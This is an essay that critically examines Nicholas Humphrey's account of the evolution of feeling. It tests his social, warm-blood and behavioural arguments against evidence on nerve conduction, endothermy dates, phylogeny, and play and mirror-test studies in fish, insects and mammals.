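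Injuries usually hurt, and food usually tastes good to a hungry animal. William James argued in the nineteenth century that this would be an odd coincidence if feelings had no effects, because burns might then just as well have been pleasant. His argument isn't conclusive, since pain may be what it is like to have a brain that is trying to get away from something. But it is some evidence of selection. It suggests that feelings evolved to steer animals towards useful things and away from harmful ones, though it doesn't support the claim about social life.

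### Could feeling be a by-product?

Humphrey assumes that "such a surprising mental faculty" can hardly be a mere by-product of brain complexity. But a by-product can be striking. Blood is bright red in almost all vertebrates because it contains haemoglobin, which selection favoured for carrying oxygen, not for its colour. Feeling might likewise be a by-product of some useful process in the brain.

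Phenomenal experience might also be partly an adaptation and partly a by-product. Fitch and colleagues report this suggestion from the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, who distinguishes sensory experiences, such as seeing red, from good and bad feelings. One of these could have evolved for its benefits, with the other as a by-product.

In Humphrey's account, the feedback loop first closed by luck, as a by-product, and selection could work on its patterns only after that. So he needs a function only for the later improvements. But if feeling has always been a by-product, when it evolved depends on what it is a by-product of. If it came with the global workspace, for example, then frogs and bees would feel too, since Humphrey grants that they have a workspace.

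Stevan Harnad, who had asked why any step in Humphrey's sequence should be felt, raises the same question about functions. In *Pondering “consciousness”*, he separates the problem of other minds from the hard problem. The problem of other minds is to find out which species feel and what they feel, and researchers can approach it only through what animals can detect and respond to. The hard problem is to explain how and why animals feel things as well as detect and respond to them. Harnad thinks anyone who wants to explain the evolutionary advantage of feeling must also solve the hard problem. By that standard, the society of selves is not enough, because it explains why an ape would benefit from modelling other apes but not why the modelling is felt.

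Humphrey could reply that the loop and the brain's reading of it are meant to explain why there is any feeling, while social life is meant to explain only why selection kept it. This reply works if feeling a pain is nothing more than the brain representing its own response in a special way, because selection for the representation would then be selection for the feeling. If the feeling is something further, selection could have favoured the representation for its usefulness, and the feeling would be a by-product, like the redness of blood. So anyone who accepts Harnad's objection also has a reason to take the by-product view seriously.

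### Solitary apes and sociable fish

The claim about social life is easier to test, because it predicts which animals should feel. Humphrey imagines genetic engineers giving an octopus phenomenal consciousness. He is fairly sure that its new sense of self would make little or no difference to its survival, so selection wouldn't maintain the new genes and they would soon disappear. The review *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* also connects a solitary life with a weaker sense of self, and gives the octopus as an example of an intelligent animal that fails to recognise itself in a mirror.

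But by the same reasoning, mammals that live alone ought to have lost their feelings, or be losing them. Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock (2013) classified breeding females as solitary in about two-thirds of some 2,500 mammal species, and inferred that the common ancestor of mammals was solitary too. Yet Humphrey doesn't exclude solitary mammals such as tigers, bears or hedgehogs from the animals that feel.

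Humphrey has known since 1976 that orangutans are an awkward case, because they seem too clever for their simple social lives. (He also mentioned wolves, which may not be clever enough for their complex ones.) When Jim Rutt asked him about orangutans, he conjectured that they once had a richer society. People may have taken young orangutans as pets and carried them by boat from mainland Asia to the islands where they now live. These orphans would have grown up without normal mothers or companions, like the monkeys Harry Harlow raised in isolation, and become bad parents. Their descendants would have inherited the isolation.

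Humphrey calls this only a hypothesis and says that some anthropologists take it seriously, but he doesn't name them. Most primatologists instead explain the solitary habits of orangutans by their food, since fruit in their forests is often too scattered to feed a group. The apes could also have walked to Borneo and Sumatra, because dry land connected both islands to the mainland when sea levels were low during the ice ages. Genetic studies suggest that the orangutans of the two islands separated hundreds of thousands of years ago, well before modern humans arrived. Even if Humphrey were right about orangutans, his hypothesis wouldn't explain the hedgehog.

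Humphrey could point out that no mammal is completely solitary, because every mother feeds her young. But a mother can look after her young without imagining how they feel. On Humphrey's account, neither strawberry poison frogs nor their tadpoles feel anything, yet the mothers carry the tadpoles to small pools and come back to feed them unfertilised eggs, and the tadpoles beg by vibrating.

Humphrey can reasonably set aside ants and bees, despite their enormous colonies. The societies he described in 1976 contain individuals with competing interests who try to outmanoeuvre one another, and most worker ants don't live like that. Some fish do compete this way, though. In 2007 Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald let male cichlids watch other males fight. The watchers then behaved as if they had worked out which of two males was stronger, even when they had never seen those two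 fight each other. Humphrey can say that cichlids do this with cognitive consciousness alone. But if a fish can keep track of its rivals without feeling anything, it is less obvious that a gorilla needs feelings to do the same.

Mice present the opposite difficulty. Humphrey thinks they feel, but there is little sign that they imagine themselves in another mouse's place. Dale Langford and colleagues (2006) found that a mouse in pain writhes more when a cagemate is writhing too. Distress seems to spread between them, but a mouse could catch another's distress without any idea of what the other is going through. Human toddlers also feel pain long before they can reliably explain that someone else has a false belief. Feeling may be necessary for understanding others in the way Humphrey describes, but it clearly isn't sufficient. If feeling is useful to a mouse at all, it must be for some other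 reason.

### A use for the first small mammals

The earliest mammals were mostly about the size of mice or shrews. They lived more than 100 million years before there were any monkeys or apes, so the rivalries of gorillas can't explain why mammals began to feel. Humphrey concedes that consciousness didn't originally have the role it has in humans, but he insists that it must have been useful at every stage of its evolution. He therefore needs to explain how it helped these small early mammals.

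Others have proposed uses that better fit a small mammal such as a shrew. LeDoux suggests that early mammals had vague feelings of rightness, like gut feelings, which made them more flexible in finding food, avoiding danger and choosing mates. He calls his ideas about animal consciousness speculation. Lacalli thinks that consciousness first allowed memory to restrain appetite. If an animal was frightened the last time it followed a certain smell, the smell brings back the fear, and the animal stops.

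Humphrey's paper appeared in a special issue on the functions of consciousness, and Fitch and colleagues summarise several other proposals from it:

- Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect consciousness with an open-ended kind of learning, which combines several senses with memory and with what is good or bad for the animal.
- Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest that good and bad feelings provide a common currency for comparing different needs, as when a hermit crab decides whether to leave its shell for another.
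- Léa Moncoucy and colleagues think that feelings first signalled roughly how good or bad things were for an animal, and that animals then began to pursue pleasant feelings for their own sake.
- Antonella Tramacere argues that time seems to slow down in danger because the mind is fitting more processing into each moment.
- Jonathan Crystal proposes that reliving past events allows an animal to use details that didn't seem important when they happened.

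None of these uses requires a society, and most of them would be as valuable to a fish as to a shrew.

A social function wouldn't necessarily give a late date either. Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller, in *The social origins of consciousness* (2025), propose that feelings helped animals stay together more than 500 million years ago. In their account, an animal felt bad when separated from its group and good when it rejoined, so it didn't need to imagine what the others were feeling. They predict that in many species, including invertebrates, social cues will attract more attention than other cues. Some studies of humans fit this prediction, such as those showing how strongly people attend to eyes and faces, but humans are a poor guide to the first social animals.

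Humphrey may do best to treat the society of selves as an important later use of phenomenal experience, which first evolved for another reason, just as feathers evolved before birds used them to fly. He would then need a different benefit for the first animals that felt. He suggests a stronger sense of independence, which he thinks became valuable when animals could keep themselves warm.

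## Warm blood, and one origin or two

Humphrey thinks warm blood gave animals both a reason to develop a phenomenal self and brains that could support one. Warm-bloodedness, or endothermy, means keeping the body at a high temperature with internally generated heat. Most mammals stay near 37 °C and most birds near 40 °C, while the temperature of a frog or a lizard depends largely on its surroundings. Humphrey's date for the origin of consciousness, 200 million years ago, depends on warm-bloodedness because no other part of his theory is tied to a date.

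### A freer life and a faster brain

When the sun goes behind a cloud, a lizard cools and its muscles and nerves slow down. But a warm-blooded mammal or bird can stay active at night, in winter and high in the mountains. In the excerpt from *Sentience*, Humphrey quotes the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who said that a free life depends on a constant internal environment. Humphrey imagines that as animals' bodies became more self-reliant, their sense of self did too.

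Humphrey suggests that insulation of the mind began with insulation of the body. He finds some support in William James, who wrote that "absolute insulation" separates one person's thoughts from another's. But James meant that nobody can have anyone else's thoughts, which is true whether or not the body is insulated, so the two kinds of insulation have little in common except the word.

Warm blood also takes away some freedom. Humphrey reports that a human has to eat nearly 50 times as often as a boa constrictor of the same size, and may need 30 times as many calories. A shrew can starve to death within hours. Warm-blooded animals depend less on the weather but much more on regular food, so it isn't obvious that they are more independent overall.

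Humphrey's other reason is that nerves conduct faster when they are warm, so a signal takes less time to travel round a feedback loop in the brain. A warm nerve cell also has a shorter refractory period, the pause after it fires during which it can't fire again. He thinks these two changes could have let the loops start sustaining themselves. In an endnote he adds that a steady temperature may also have mattered. If nerve speed changed with the weather, the attractors might change shape, and red might not feel the same from one day to the next.

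Humphrey regards it as a very lucky accident that one change in the body did all this. He notes that warm blood also protects animals from most fungal infections and reduces the energy each nerve impulse uses, which is lowest at about 37 °C. That makes a big brain easier to sustain. Mammals and birds have much bigger brains than reptiles of the same weight, so if only mammals and birds feel, the size of their brains might explain it as well as the speed of their nerves.

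### How much faster?

Humphrey says that nerves conduct about 5% faster for each degree of warming, and he has drawn three different estimates of the overall speedup from this figure. In the book, he says that warming from 15 °C to 37 °C would have more than doubled the speed of the brain's circuits. In the Royal Society paper, he says it "nearly tripled", and on The Jim Rutt Show he said it increased about fourfold, starting from 12 °C.

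The answers differ partly because there are two ways to apply a 5% gain per degree. If each degree adds 5% of the original speed, 22 degrees add 110%, and the nerves end up 2.1 times as fast. If each degree adds 5% of the speed already reached, the gains compound, and the nerves end up about 2.9 times as fast (1.05²²).

| Warming | Degrees | If the gains add | If the gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|
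| 15 °C to 37 °C, a typical mammal | 22 | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 15 °C to 40 °C, a typical bird | 25 | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 °C to 40 °C, the widest range in the interview | 28 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |

So "about four times" requires the lowest starting temperature, the highest final one and compounding.

The 5% figure is similar to the one neurologists use. *The Effect of Local Cooling at the Elbow on Nerve Conduction Velocity* reports that human nerves lose about 5% of their conduction speed, or 2.4 metres per second, for each degree of cooling. Stegeman and De Weerd (1982), in *Modelling compound action potentials of peripheral nerves in situ*, measured a nerve in the leg between 21 °C and 39 °C and found that the speed of its fastest fibres rose linearly, by 1.9 metres per second per degree. Kim (2006), in *Temperature in Nerve Conduction and Electromyography*, also describes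 a straight line over the normal range. But that line should not be extended far. If 2.4 metres per second is 5% of the speed, the full speed is 48 metres per second, and a nerve that lost 2.4 with every degree would stop conducting after 20 degrees of cooling, which is less than the 22 degrees Humphrey's argument requires.

These are also nerves in the arms and legs, whereas his loops are in the brain. A better test comes from Li, Velumian and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Studying the Physiology and Pathophysiology*. They cut strips from the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, in mice. Then they warmed the strips from 21 °C to 36 °C and timed electrical signals along them. Signals in fibres with myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up conduction, went from 1.37 to 2.73 metres per second. In fibres without myelin they went from 0.34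 to 0.70. Both speeds roughly doubled in 15 degrees, which is what compounding at just under 5% per degree predicts. (The paper gives the factor for a ten-degree rise as about 1.3, but its own speeds imply about 1.6.)

Pain fibres in mouse skin speed up less with warming. *Temperature increase significantly enhances nociceptive responses of C-fibers* reports conduction speeds of 0.049 metres per second at 20 °C and 0.095 at 40 °C, a rise of about 3.4% per degree. At that rate, the speed would roughly double over Humphrey's 22 degrees.

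A signal also has to cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and warmth affects these more than it affects impulses. According to *Brain temperature and its role in physiology and pathophysiology*, the processes behind nerve activity run on average 2.3 times faster for every 10 °C of warming. If that held down to 15 °C, they would run about six times faster at 37 °C than at 15 °C. Humphrey's figures may therefore understate how much warming speeds up a whole loop.

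However, all these measurements come from cooling the nerves of warm-blooded animals, and animals that live in the cold have nerves adapted to it. One Antarctic relative of the sandhopper has faster nerves at its normal temperature than a similar-sized crustacean from the British coast has at its own. Antarctic fish compensate only partly, and their nerves are still two or three times slower than those of fish from milder seas. Cooling a mouse's nerves to 15 °C may therefore exaggerate how slow a frog's nerves are at that temperature.

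### Would a faster loop be more likely to sustain itself?

If warming an animal speeds up its nerve signals and its nerve cells' recovery equally, it doesn't change whether a signal can keep going round a loop. For example, if a signal in a cold animal takes 9 milliseconds to go round and each cell needs 3 milliseconds to recover after firing, the signal returns to a cell that is ready to fire again. If warming makes everything three times as fast, the signal returns after 3 milliseconds to a cell that needs 1 to recover, so the loop still works. If the cold cell needed 12 milliseconds to recover, the signal would return too early, and it would still do so in the warm animal, where it would return after 3 milliseconds to a cell that needs 4.

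Humphrey says that warmth shortens the refractory period by roughly the same proportion as it speeds up conduction. If so, warmth makes the loop faster but no more likely to sustain itself. Faster conduction alone would make the loop less likely to sustain itself, because the signal would return before the cell had recovered. Recovery may not have been much of an obstacle anyway. Li and colleagues found that mouse fibres at room temperature could begin to fire again after 1.5 milliseconds, although the number responding stayed reduced for at least 15 milliseconds. At the speed of the myelinated fibres, a signal would take about 7 milliseconds to travel 1 centimetre.

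The equations for feedback loops lead to the same conclusion. In the two simple examples given earlier, the steady level of activity depends on the gain (how strongly the loop feeds activity back), not on the delay. A shorter delay lets a briefer stimulus switch the loop on, which might be useful, but it doesn't create a sustained state where there was none.

Warmth could still help if it raised the loop's gain, making it feed back more strongly. Li and colleagues observed that impulses travelling along different fibres arrived closer together in warm tissue. Many nerve cells fire only when several signals reach them at about the same time, so better timing could raise the gain. This seems a more promising argument for Humphrey than the one about delay, though someone would have to measure whether the gain rises and by how much.

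Humphrey's evidence that heat encourages feedback is that a high fever can cause an epileptic seizure. But people usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole brain, so runaway feedback isn't the kind his theory needs. More heat also doesn't always increase activity. Pekala, Szkudlarek and Raastad (2016), in *Typical gray matter axons in mammalian brain fail to conduct action potentials*, found that above 39 °C the thin fibres without myelin in slices of rat brain passed on fewer impulses.

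How long a loop takes depends on myelin and fibre width as well as temperature. In the mouse strips, fibres with myelin were about four times as fast as those without it, whether the tissue was warm or cool, and a cool fibre with myelin was twice as fast as a warm one without. Fish, frogs and lizards all have myelin, and their ancestors had it long before any mammal or bird existed. Doubling the width of a myelinated fibre roughly doubles its speed, about as much as warming it by 15 degrees does.

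The delay also depends on the size of the brain. A signal travelling at 1.37 metres per second takes about 7 milliseconds to get round a 1-centimetre loop in a small, cool brain, while one travelling at 2.73 metres per second takes about 37 milliseconds to get round a 10-centimetre loop in a large, warm brain. If short delays made feeling possible, a cold frog would have an advantage over an elephant. The relevant comparison for Humphrey is between an early mammal and its slightly cooler ancestor, which had a brain of similar size. The temperature difference between those two was probably much smaller than 22 degrees.

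### When animals became warm

Fossils don't preserve body temperature, so palaeontologists look for features that depend on it. Araújo, David and colleagues (2022), in *Inner ear biomechanics reveals a Late Triassic origin for mammalian endothermy*, used the semicircular ducts, the fluid-filled tubes in the inner ear that detect turns of the head. The fluid gets runnier as it warms, which would change how the ear responds to movement. A warm-blooded animal therefore needs ducts that are narrower and differ in other aspects of their shape to sense its movements properly.

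The team examined the ears of 56 extinct species related to the ancestors of mammals and found that ear shape changed abruptly about 233 million years ago. Body temperature rose by 5 to 9 °C at the same time, according to Scimex's *Mammals' ears reveal when we became warm blooded*. Kenneth Angielczyk, the senior author, said in the Natural History Museum's *Paper sheds light on origin warm bloodedness in mammals* that earlier methods had often given vague or conflicting results, and that the team had validated this one on a very large number of living species.

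Chemical evidence suggests an earlier date. The proportions of different forms of oxygen in an animal's bones and teeth depend partly on its body temperature. *Oxygen isotopes suggest elevated thermometabolism within multiple Permo-Triassic therapsid clades* compared these proportions in mammals' extinct relatives and in other animals that lived alongside them. It concluded that warm blood began in the line leading to mammals in the middle to late Permian, roughly 260 million years ago, and that some dicynodonts, a group of tusked plant-eaters with no living descendants, became warm-blooded separately.

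Other fossils suggest that the change wasn't complete even 200 million years ago. In 2020 Elis Newham and colleagues counted the growth rings in the teeth of two of the earliest kinds of mammal, both about the size of a shrew or a mouse. One lived for up to 14 years and the other for up to 9. Today, wild mammals of that size usually die within a year or two. The researchers inferred that these early mammals lived at a slower pace than modern ones, more like reptiles.

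The dates for the bird line are no more settled. *Evolution of Adaptive Non-Shivering Thermogenesis in Mammals*, a review that calls the fossil evidence limited and mostly indirect, describes a 2024 study by Alfio Chiarenza and colleagues of where dinosaurs lived. Theropods, the group that includes the ancestors of birds, and the plant-eating ornithischians spread from the tropics to the polar regions, which suggests that they made their own heat. The giant long-necked sauropods mostly stayed in warmer places. Chiarenza and colleagues date the change to warm blood to about 180 million years ago. In 2022, Jasmina Wiemann and colleagues studied chemical traces of metabolism in fossil bones and concluded that the common ancestor of dinosaurs and pterosaurs, which lived more than 230 million years ago, already had a high metabolic rate.

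Two hundred million years ago is therefore a reasonable round date for a time when both lines included fairly warm animals, but the possible dates for the start of warm blood span about 80 million years. An error of that size hardly weakens Humphrey's main claim, since even 260 million years ago is only half as far back as the first vertebrates.

The 5 to 9 °C rise is a bigger problem for Humphrey's argument. At 5% per degree, compounded, it would have made nerves 28% to 55% faster. Humphrey gets a tripling by comparing a mammal with an animal at 15 °C, but the immediate ancestors of warm-blooded animals weren't necessarily that cold, since many lived in hot climates. If warm blood arrived gradually, no generation had much faster nerves than the one before. There was no sudden tripling of nerve speed to cause a sudden switch, though such a switch is still possible because a loop can pass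 a critical value while its nerves change slowly.

### Warm lizards, warm fish and cool mammals

The desert iguana, a North American lizard, prefers to keep its body at about 38 °C when active, which makes its brain as warm as a mouse's. If the loops needed only speed, the iguana ought to be able to feel something every sunny day and lose that ability every night, yet Humphrey counts lizards among the animals that feel nothing.

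He could answer that the iguana's temperature isn't steady enough, or that it leads the wrong sort of life. But requiring a steady temperature is also a problem for mammals, whose brain temperatures vary. Their brains warm up when they are active or excited, by up to about 3 °C in rats, which would change the speed of conduction by some 15%. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* notes that a change of 1 °C or less can alter how parts of the nervous system work. Yet red doesn't generally look different to people with a fever. Either the attractors tolerate some variation, or the brain compensates for it.

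Nerve circuits can keep their pattern as the temperature changes. A crab studied in *Temperature-robust activity patterns arise from coordinated axonal Sodium channel properties* lives in water between 5 °C and 25 °C. As the water warms, its nerves conduct faster, but the circuit that works its stomach keeps producing a usable rhythm, partly because the different nerves speed up by similar amounts over much of that range. A loop in a lizard's brain might keep its pattern in the same way. And if consciousness depended on a steady temperature, Antarctic fish would be among the best candidates for it, because their surroundings vary by less than four degrees all year.

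Some fish make their own heat. In 2015 Nicholas Wegner and colleagues reported that the opah, a large, round fish of the open ocean, keeps its whole body about 5 °C warmer than the water, using heat from the muscles that flap its fins. Bluefin tuna warm their swimming muscles, eyes and brains, and cross whole oceans. They fit Humphrey's picture of an animal released from the limits of its surroundings well. He can exclude them because their brains are usually well below 37 °C, but then he needs to say how warm a brain must be for consciousness.

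Humphrey cites the swordfish as evidence that warming helps the senses. A swordfish has an organ that heats its eyes and brain when it dives into cold water. He writes that this makes its "visual acuity" ten times better, citing a 2005 study by Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant. Acuity usually means the ability to see fine detail, but the study measured how fast a light could flicker before the retina stopped responding to the separate flashes. Warming the retina by 10 to 15 °C improves this by up to ten times, as *The temporal structure of the inner retina at a single glance* also reports. The faster response helps a swordfish follow fast-moving prey. In Humphrey's terms, this is better perception, which he thinks needs no felt sensation.

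On Humphrey's account, the swordfish therefore shows that an animal can heat its brain, and benefit greatly, without feeling anything. The bumblebee shows this too. Before taking off on a cold morning, it shivers its flight muscles until its thorax is above 30 °C, and some of the heat reaches its head. Its brain is only a few millimetres across, so its loops must be very short. Humphrey thinks bumblebees are probably conscious in the cognitive sense but don't feel.

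Naked mole-rats are the opposite case, mammals that regulate their body temperature poorly. These almost hairless rodents live underground in large colonies, usually at about 32 °C. When one is alone, its body temperature rises and falls with the air temperature. If Humphrey is right that mammals feel, then an animal can feel without a steady body temperature and with nerves about a fifth slower than a mouse's. A person whose body has cooled to 34 or 35 °C also still feels the cold, though they form memories badly.

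Hibernation is less of a problem for Humphrey. An Arctic ground squirrel can cool to just below 0 °C for weeks, and probably feels nothing until it warms up again. Its loops must then be able to return to their earlier pattern. But if a brain can recover its attractors after cooling, a lizard's cold nights are a weaker reason to rule it out as conscious.

Humphrey's best reply to all these cases is that warm blood helped feeling to begin but is not needed to sustain it. The ancestors of naked mole-rats were fully warm-blooded, and the loops they passed on may now work at lower temperatures. He also requires an animal to have both a suitable brain and a use for a phenomenal self, so a tuna, despite its warm brain, may never have needed such a self. This is consistent, but the explanation now depends mostly on how the animal lives. Humphrey brought in warm blood to explain why feeling started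 when it did, and if heat is neither enough to produce feeling nor necessary to sustain it, his date for its origin becomes much less certain.

### One origin or two

Humphrey writes in his book that warm blood evolved separately in mammals and birds, so feeling should have started twice. But when Jim Rutt asked him whether it did, he said feeling might go back to a primitive ancestor of both groups. He immediately added that it probably depended on warm blood.

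Both statements can be true only if that ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, was warm-blooded. Most biologists think it wasn't. Gordon Grigg and colleagues argued in 2022 that it may have been, because muscles seem to make heat by a similar chemical process in mammals and birds, and because signs of warm blood appear early in both lines. Mammals and birds would then have inherited warm blood, and reptiles would have lost it. Humphrey could keep his answer, but feeling would be more than 100 million years older than he says.

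Biologists often approach a question like this by counting changes on the family tree. Birds' closest living relatives are the crocodilians, followed by turtles, and then by the branch that contains lizards, snakes and the lizard-like tuatara of New Zealand. Mammals are on a separate branch from all of these animals. Humphrey thinks that mammals and birds feel and the rest don't, a pattern that could have evolved in several ways.

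| What happened | Gains | Losses | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling evolved separately in the mammal and bird lines | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| It evolved once, in the common ancestor, and disappeared in lizards and snakes, in turtles and in crocodilians | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| It evolved in the common ancestor, disappeared in the first reptiles and evolved again in the bird line | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Separate origins require the fewest changes. But counting changes treats gains and losses as equally likely, and complex traits are usually easier to lose than to evolve, as with cave fish, which have lost their eyes many times.

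Suppose a line of animals has a probability p of gaining feeling and a probability q of losing it. Leaving aside the branches where nothing happens, the probability of two gains is p², and that of one gain and three losses is pq³. A single origin is therefore more likely when p is less than q³, which means below one in a thousand if q is one in ten, or below one in eight if q is one in two.

Humphrey argues that an octopus would soon lose feeling because it has no use for it. This is a reason to think q is high. If turtles, lizards and crocodilians have no use for feeling either, three separate losses are quite believable. His argument therefore fits a single early origin better than it fits the separate origins his book implies.

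One change is also enough if the common ancestor of mammals and birds felt and no line descended from it lost the ability. In that case, lizards, turtles and crocodilians feel too. Counting changes therefore favours two origins only on the assumption that reptiles don't feel.

Comparing brains might help decide between these histories. Birds don't have a layered cortex like a mammal's, but Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, argue that birds have the kind of brain organisation that consciousness may require. Fitch and colleagues single out the pair's evidence that the sensory areas of a bird's forebrain have cortex-like wiring, and that activity in an area called the nidopallium caudolaterale matches what a bird reports. A single origin would be more plausible if mammals and birds had inherited this organisation from their common ancestor. But in 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña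 and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos, and concluded that similar circuits had evolved separately. That favours two origins if feeling depends on these circuits.

Two origins would be more of a problem for Humphrey than for Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whose book is reviewed in Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019). They think consciousness evolved at least three times, since the open-ended learning they connect it with could have arisen independently in different animals. In *Sentience*, Humphrey wondered whether consciousness was an accident confined to Earth, and he told Rutt he would bet that phenomenal consciousness exists nowhere else in the universe. He expects life and intelligence, and probably cognitive consciousness, to be found in many places. But he thinks the events that led to feeling were so unusual that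 they might not happen again even if life on Earth started over. He says this gives us "an awful responsibility".

It would be strange for something that unlikely to happen twice on one planet, in neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree, within a few tens of millions of years. If feeling did evolve twice, then animals of the right kind probably develop it fairly easily once they are warm-blooded.

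Humphrey could answer that the unlikely part happened only once, in a common ancestor of mammals and birds that had already turned its bodily responses inwards and had the beginnings of the loop. Both lines inherited these changes, and warm blood then completed the process separately in each. Sentience could then have evolved twice on Earth and still be absent elsewhere. This may also be what he meant when he told Rutt that sentience went back to a shared ancestor. The last step, becoming warm-blooded, wouldn't be especially rare, since tuna, opahs and perhaps dicynodonts became warm in their own ways.

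But lizards descend from that ancestor too. Unless they have lost the loop, a desert iguana basking at 38 °C has both the inherited preparation and a warm brain. Humphrey would have to show that it still lacks something. Nobody can yet recognise the loop in a living brain, so he has to look for the difference in the iguana's behaviour.

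## Testing animals for experience by their behaviour

Natural selection could have favoured feeling only for its effects, so Humphrey reasons that scientists should be able to tell which animals feel by observing the right kinds of behaviour.

### What a feeling animal should do

Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that the self an animal builds from its sensations isn't complete at birth. The animal has to charge it, like a battery, and each new experience helps the animal understand others that have the same experience. Natural selection should therefore have given sentient animals a drive to seek sensations that bring no practical benefit at the time. He calls this drive qualiaphilia, from "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. He also uses the drive to explain why every human culture has music and visual art.

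In the Royal Society paper, Humphrey proposes five questions to ask about an animal:

1. Does it have a robust sense of self, centred on what it senses?
2. Does it give itself pleasure, seeking sensations for their own sake?
3. Does it have notions of "I" and "you"?
4. Does it carry a sense of its own identity forward in time?
5. Does it use its own mind to understand what others feel?

Humphrey accepts that no single answer settles whether an animal has experiences, but he thinks the answers add up. They do so only to the extent that they are independent. A clever, sociable animal with a long childhood will probably play, keep track of its companions and remember its past whether or not it feels anything, so five positive answers for such an animal may be little better evidence than one.

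Passing a test can also be much stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose half of sentient species play, but only 5% of non-sentient species do. Seeing a species play then multiplies the odds that it is sentient by 10 (0.5/0.05), while failing to see it play only about halves them (0.5/0.95). If 95% of sentient species played, a failure would divide the odds by 19. Humphrey uses failures to exclude most of the animal kingdom, so he needs nearly every sentient species to show the signs. Yet he concedes in his book that some odd mammals and birds may pass none of the tests.

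His verdicts are as follows.

| Animals | Verdict | What he points to |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Sentient | Chimpanzees and dogs revel in sensation, and mammals masturbate |
| Birds | Sentient | Ravens revel in sensation, and parrots have a sense of themselves |
| Reptiles | Not sentient | Lizards don't show the signs |
| Fish | Not sentient | He relies mostly on their brains and way of life |
| Octopuses | Intelligent but not sentient | They don't seek sensations, and have little sense of themselves or of other minds |
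| Insects | Not sentient | Experiments on play in bees don't convince him |

Even among mammals, the results are uneven. Humphrey tried for a long time to interest monkeys in pictures and music, and failed. He told Jim Rutt that animals don't much like music. The monkeys did react strongly to coloured light. He says that in a red room their hair stood on end and they urinated and fidgeted, while a blue room calmed them. But strong reactions to colour can't be a sign of sentience on his view, because frogs have them too. In the 1960s the psychologist W. R. A. Muntz found that frogs prefer to jump towards blue light, perhaps because it usually leads them to open water.

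### Bees, flies and fish at play

Biologists who study play mostly use Gordon Burghardt's criteria. The behaviour must not be fully useful at the time, and the animal must do it voluntarily. It must differ from the serious version of the same behaviour, and the animal must repeat it, but not rigidly. The animal must also be safe, healthy and reasonably well fed.

Bumblebees seem to meet these criteria. Lars Chittka, who studies insect minds in London, had trained bees to roll small balls to a goal in return for nectar. Mind Matters (2023) quotes him recalling that some bees rolled the balls even without a reward. His group tested this in an experiment published in 2022. They gave 45 bees a clear path from the nest to a feeding area, with wooden balls on either side. The bees kept leaving the path to roll balls, some only once and one 117 times. The researchers then let 42 other bees explore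 two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. After the researchers removed the balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber where the balls had been. Young bees rolled more than older ones, much as young mammals play more than adults.

Humphrey told Rutt that this was a good place to look but that the evidence didn't convince him. He didn't say why. He might say that a bee rolling a ball is practising skills it needs to handle flowers, so selection could have made rolling rewarding without making it felt. But a kitten that pounces on a ball of wool is practising too, and Humphrey counts kittens as sentient.

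Practice is a less obvious explanation for what some fruit flies do. In 2025 Tilman Triphan, Clara Ferreira and Wolf Huetteroth put flies one at a time into an arena with a small spinning carousel. Many flies avoided it, but some went back to it repeatedly and stayed on while it spun. When two carousels spun alternately, some of these flies moved from one to the other. They got no food, mate or shelter from the carousels. Humphrey would have a good example of thrill-seeking if a monkey did the same.

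Humphrey's example of masturbation has similar problems. He says all mammals do it and invertebrates hardly do. In 2018 Shir Zer-Krispil and colleagues altered male fruit flies so that red light activated the nerve cells that make them ejaculate. The flies gathered in the red-lit part of their enclosure and learned to prefer a smell that the researchers had paired with the light. Among reptiles, small male marine iguanas ejaculate before they mate and keep the sperm ready, because larger males often pull them off a female before they can finish. Humphrey could say the iguanas don't do this for its own sake, since it is useful, but masturbation may be useful to mammals too, for instance by replacing old sperm.

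Fish and reptiles have also done things that look like play or the pursuit of pleasant sensations. Burghardt and two colleagues filmed three cichlid fish striking a weighted thermometer that righted itself each time, and counted more than 1,400 bouts. Surgeonfish on coral reefs let small cleaner fish brush against them. When Marta Soares and colleagues gave captive surgeonfish a moving model of a cleaner fish, the surgeonfish pressed themselves against it, and their levels of a stress hormone fell. A softshell turtle called Pigface, who lived alone in a zoo in Washington, spent much of his time pushing balls and hoops around his tank.

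These animals found something rewarding, in the sense that they came back for more. Humphrey could reply that an unfeeling animal would also come back, since a taste for novelty helps any animal that learns. He would then need a way to tell felt reward from unfelt reward that doesn't depend on the animal being a mammal or a bird.

### Mirrors, memory and other selves

Humphrey's third question, about "I" and "you", recalls the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then put dye on their faces while they were under anaesthetic. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own faces, but monkeys didn't.

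Humphrey admires the mirror test but no longer trusts it much. He told Rutt that gorillas fail it, although some have passed. He also said that dogs fail it, but a little later said that collies and poodles pass. He suggests that some animals fail because they realise, correctly, that the thing in the mirror can't be them, while others may "cheat" and pass without a sense of self. Both suggestions are reasonable, but by using them together he can set aside any result he doesn't expect.

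The result that fits his theory worst comes from the cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a parasite-like brown mark under the skin of the wrasses' throats, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of the four fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after looking at their reflections. Critics suspected that the mark itched. In a second study, in 2022, all 14 new fish scraped at a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. They ignored blue and green marks and didn't scrape after seeing a mark on another fish.

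The following year, Kohda's group showed wrasses photographs. Fish that were used to mirrors attacked pictures of strangers but left pictures of themselves alone. Six of eight scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark on it. More recently, the group marked fish before first showing them a mirror, and the fish began scraping within hours instead of days. Some carried a piece of shrimp up to the glass, dropped it and watched the reflection fall, as if to find out how the mirror worked.

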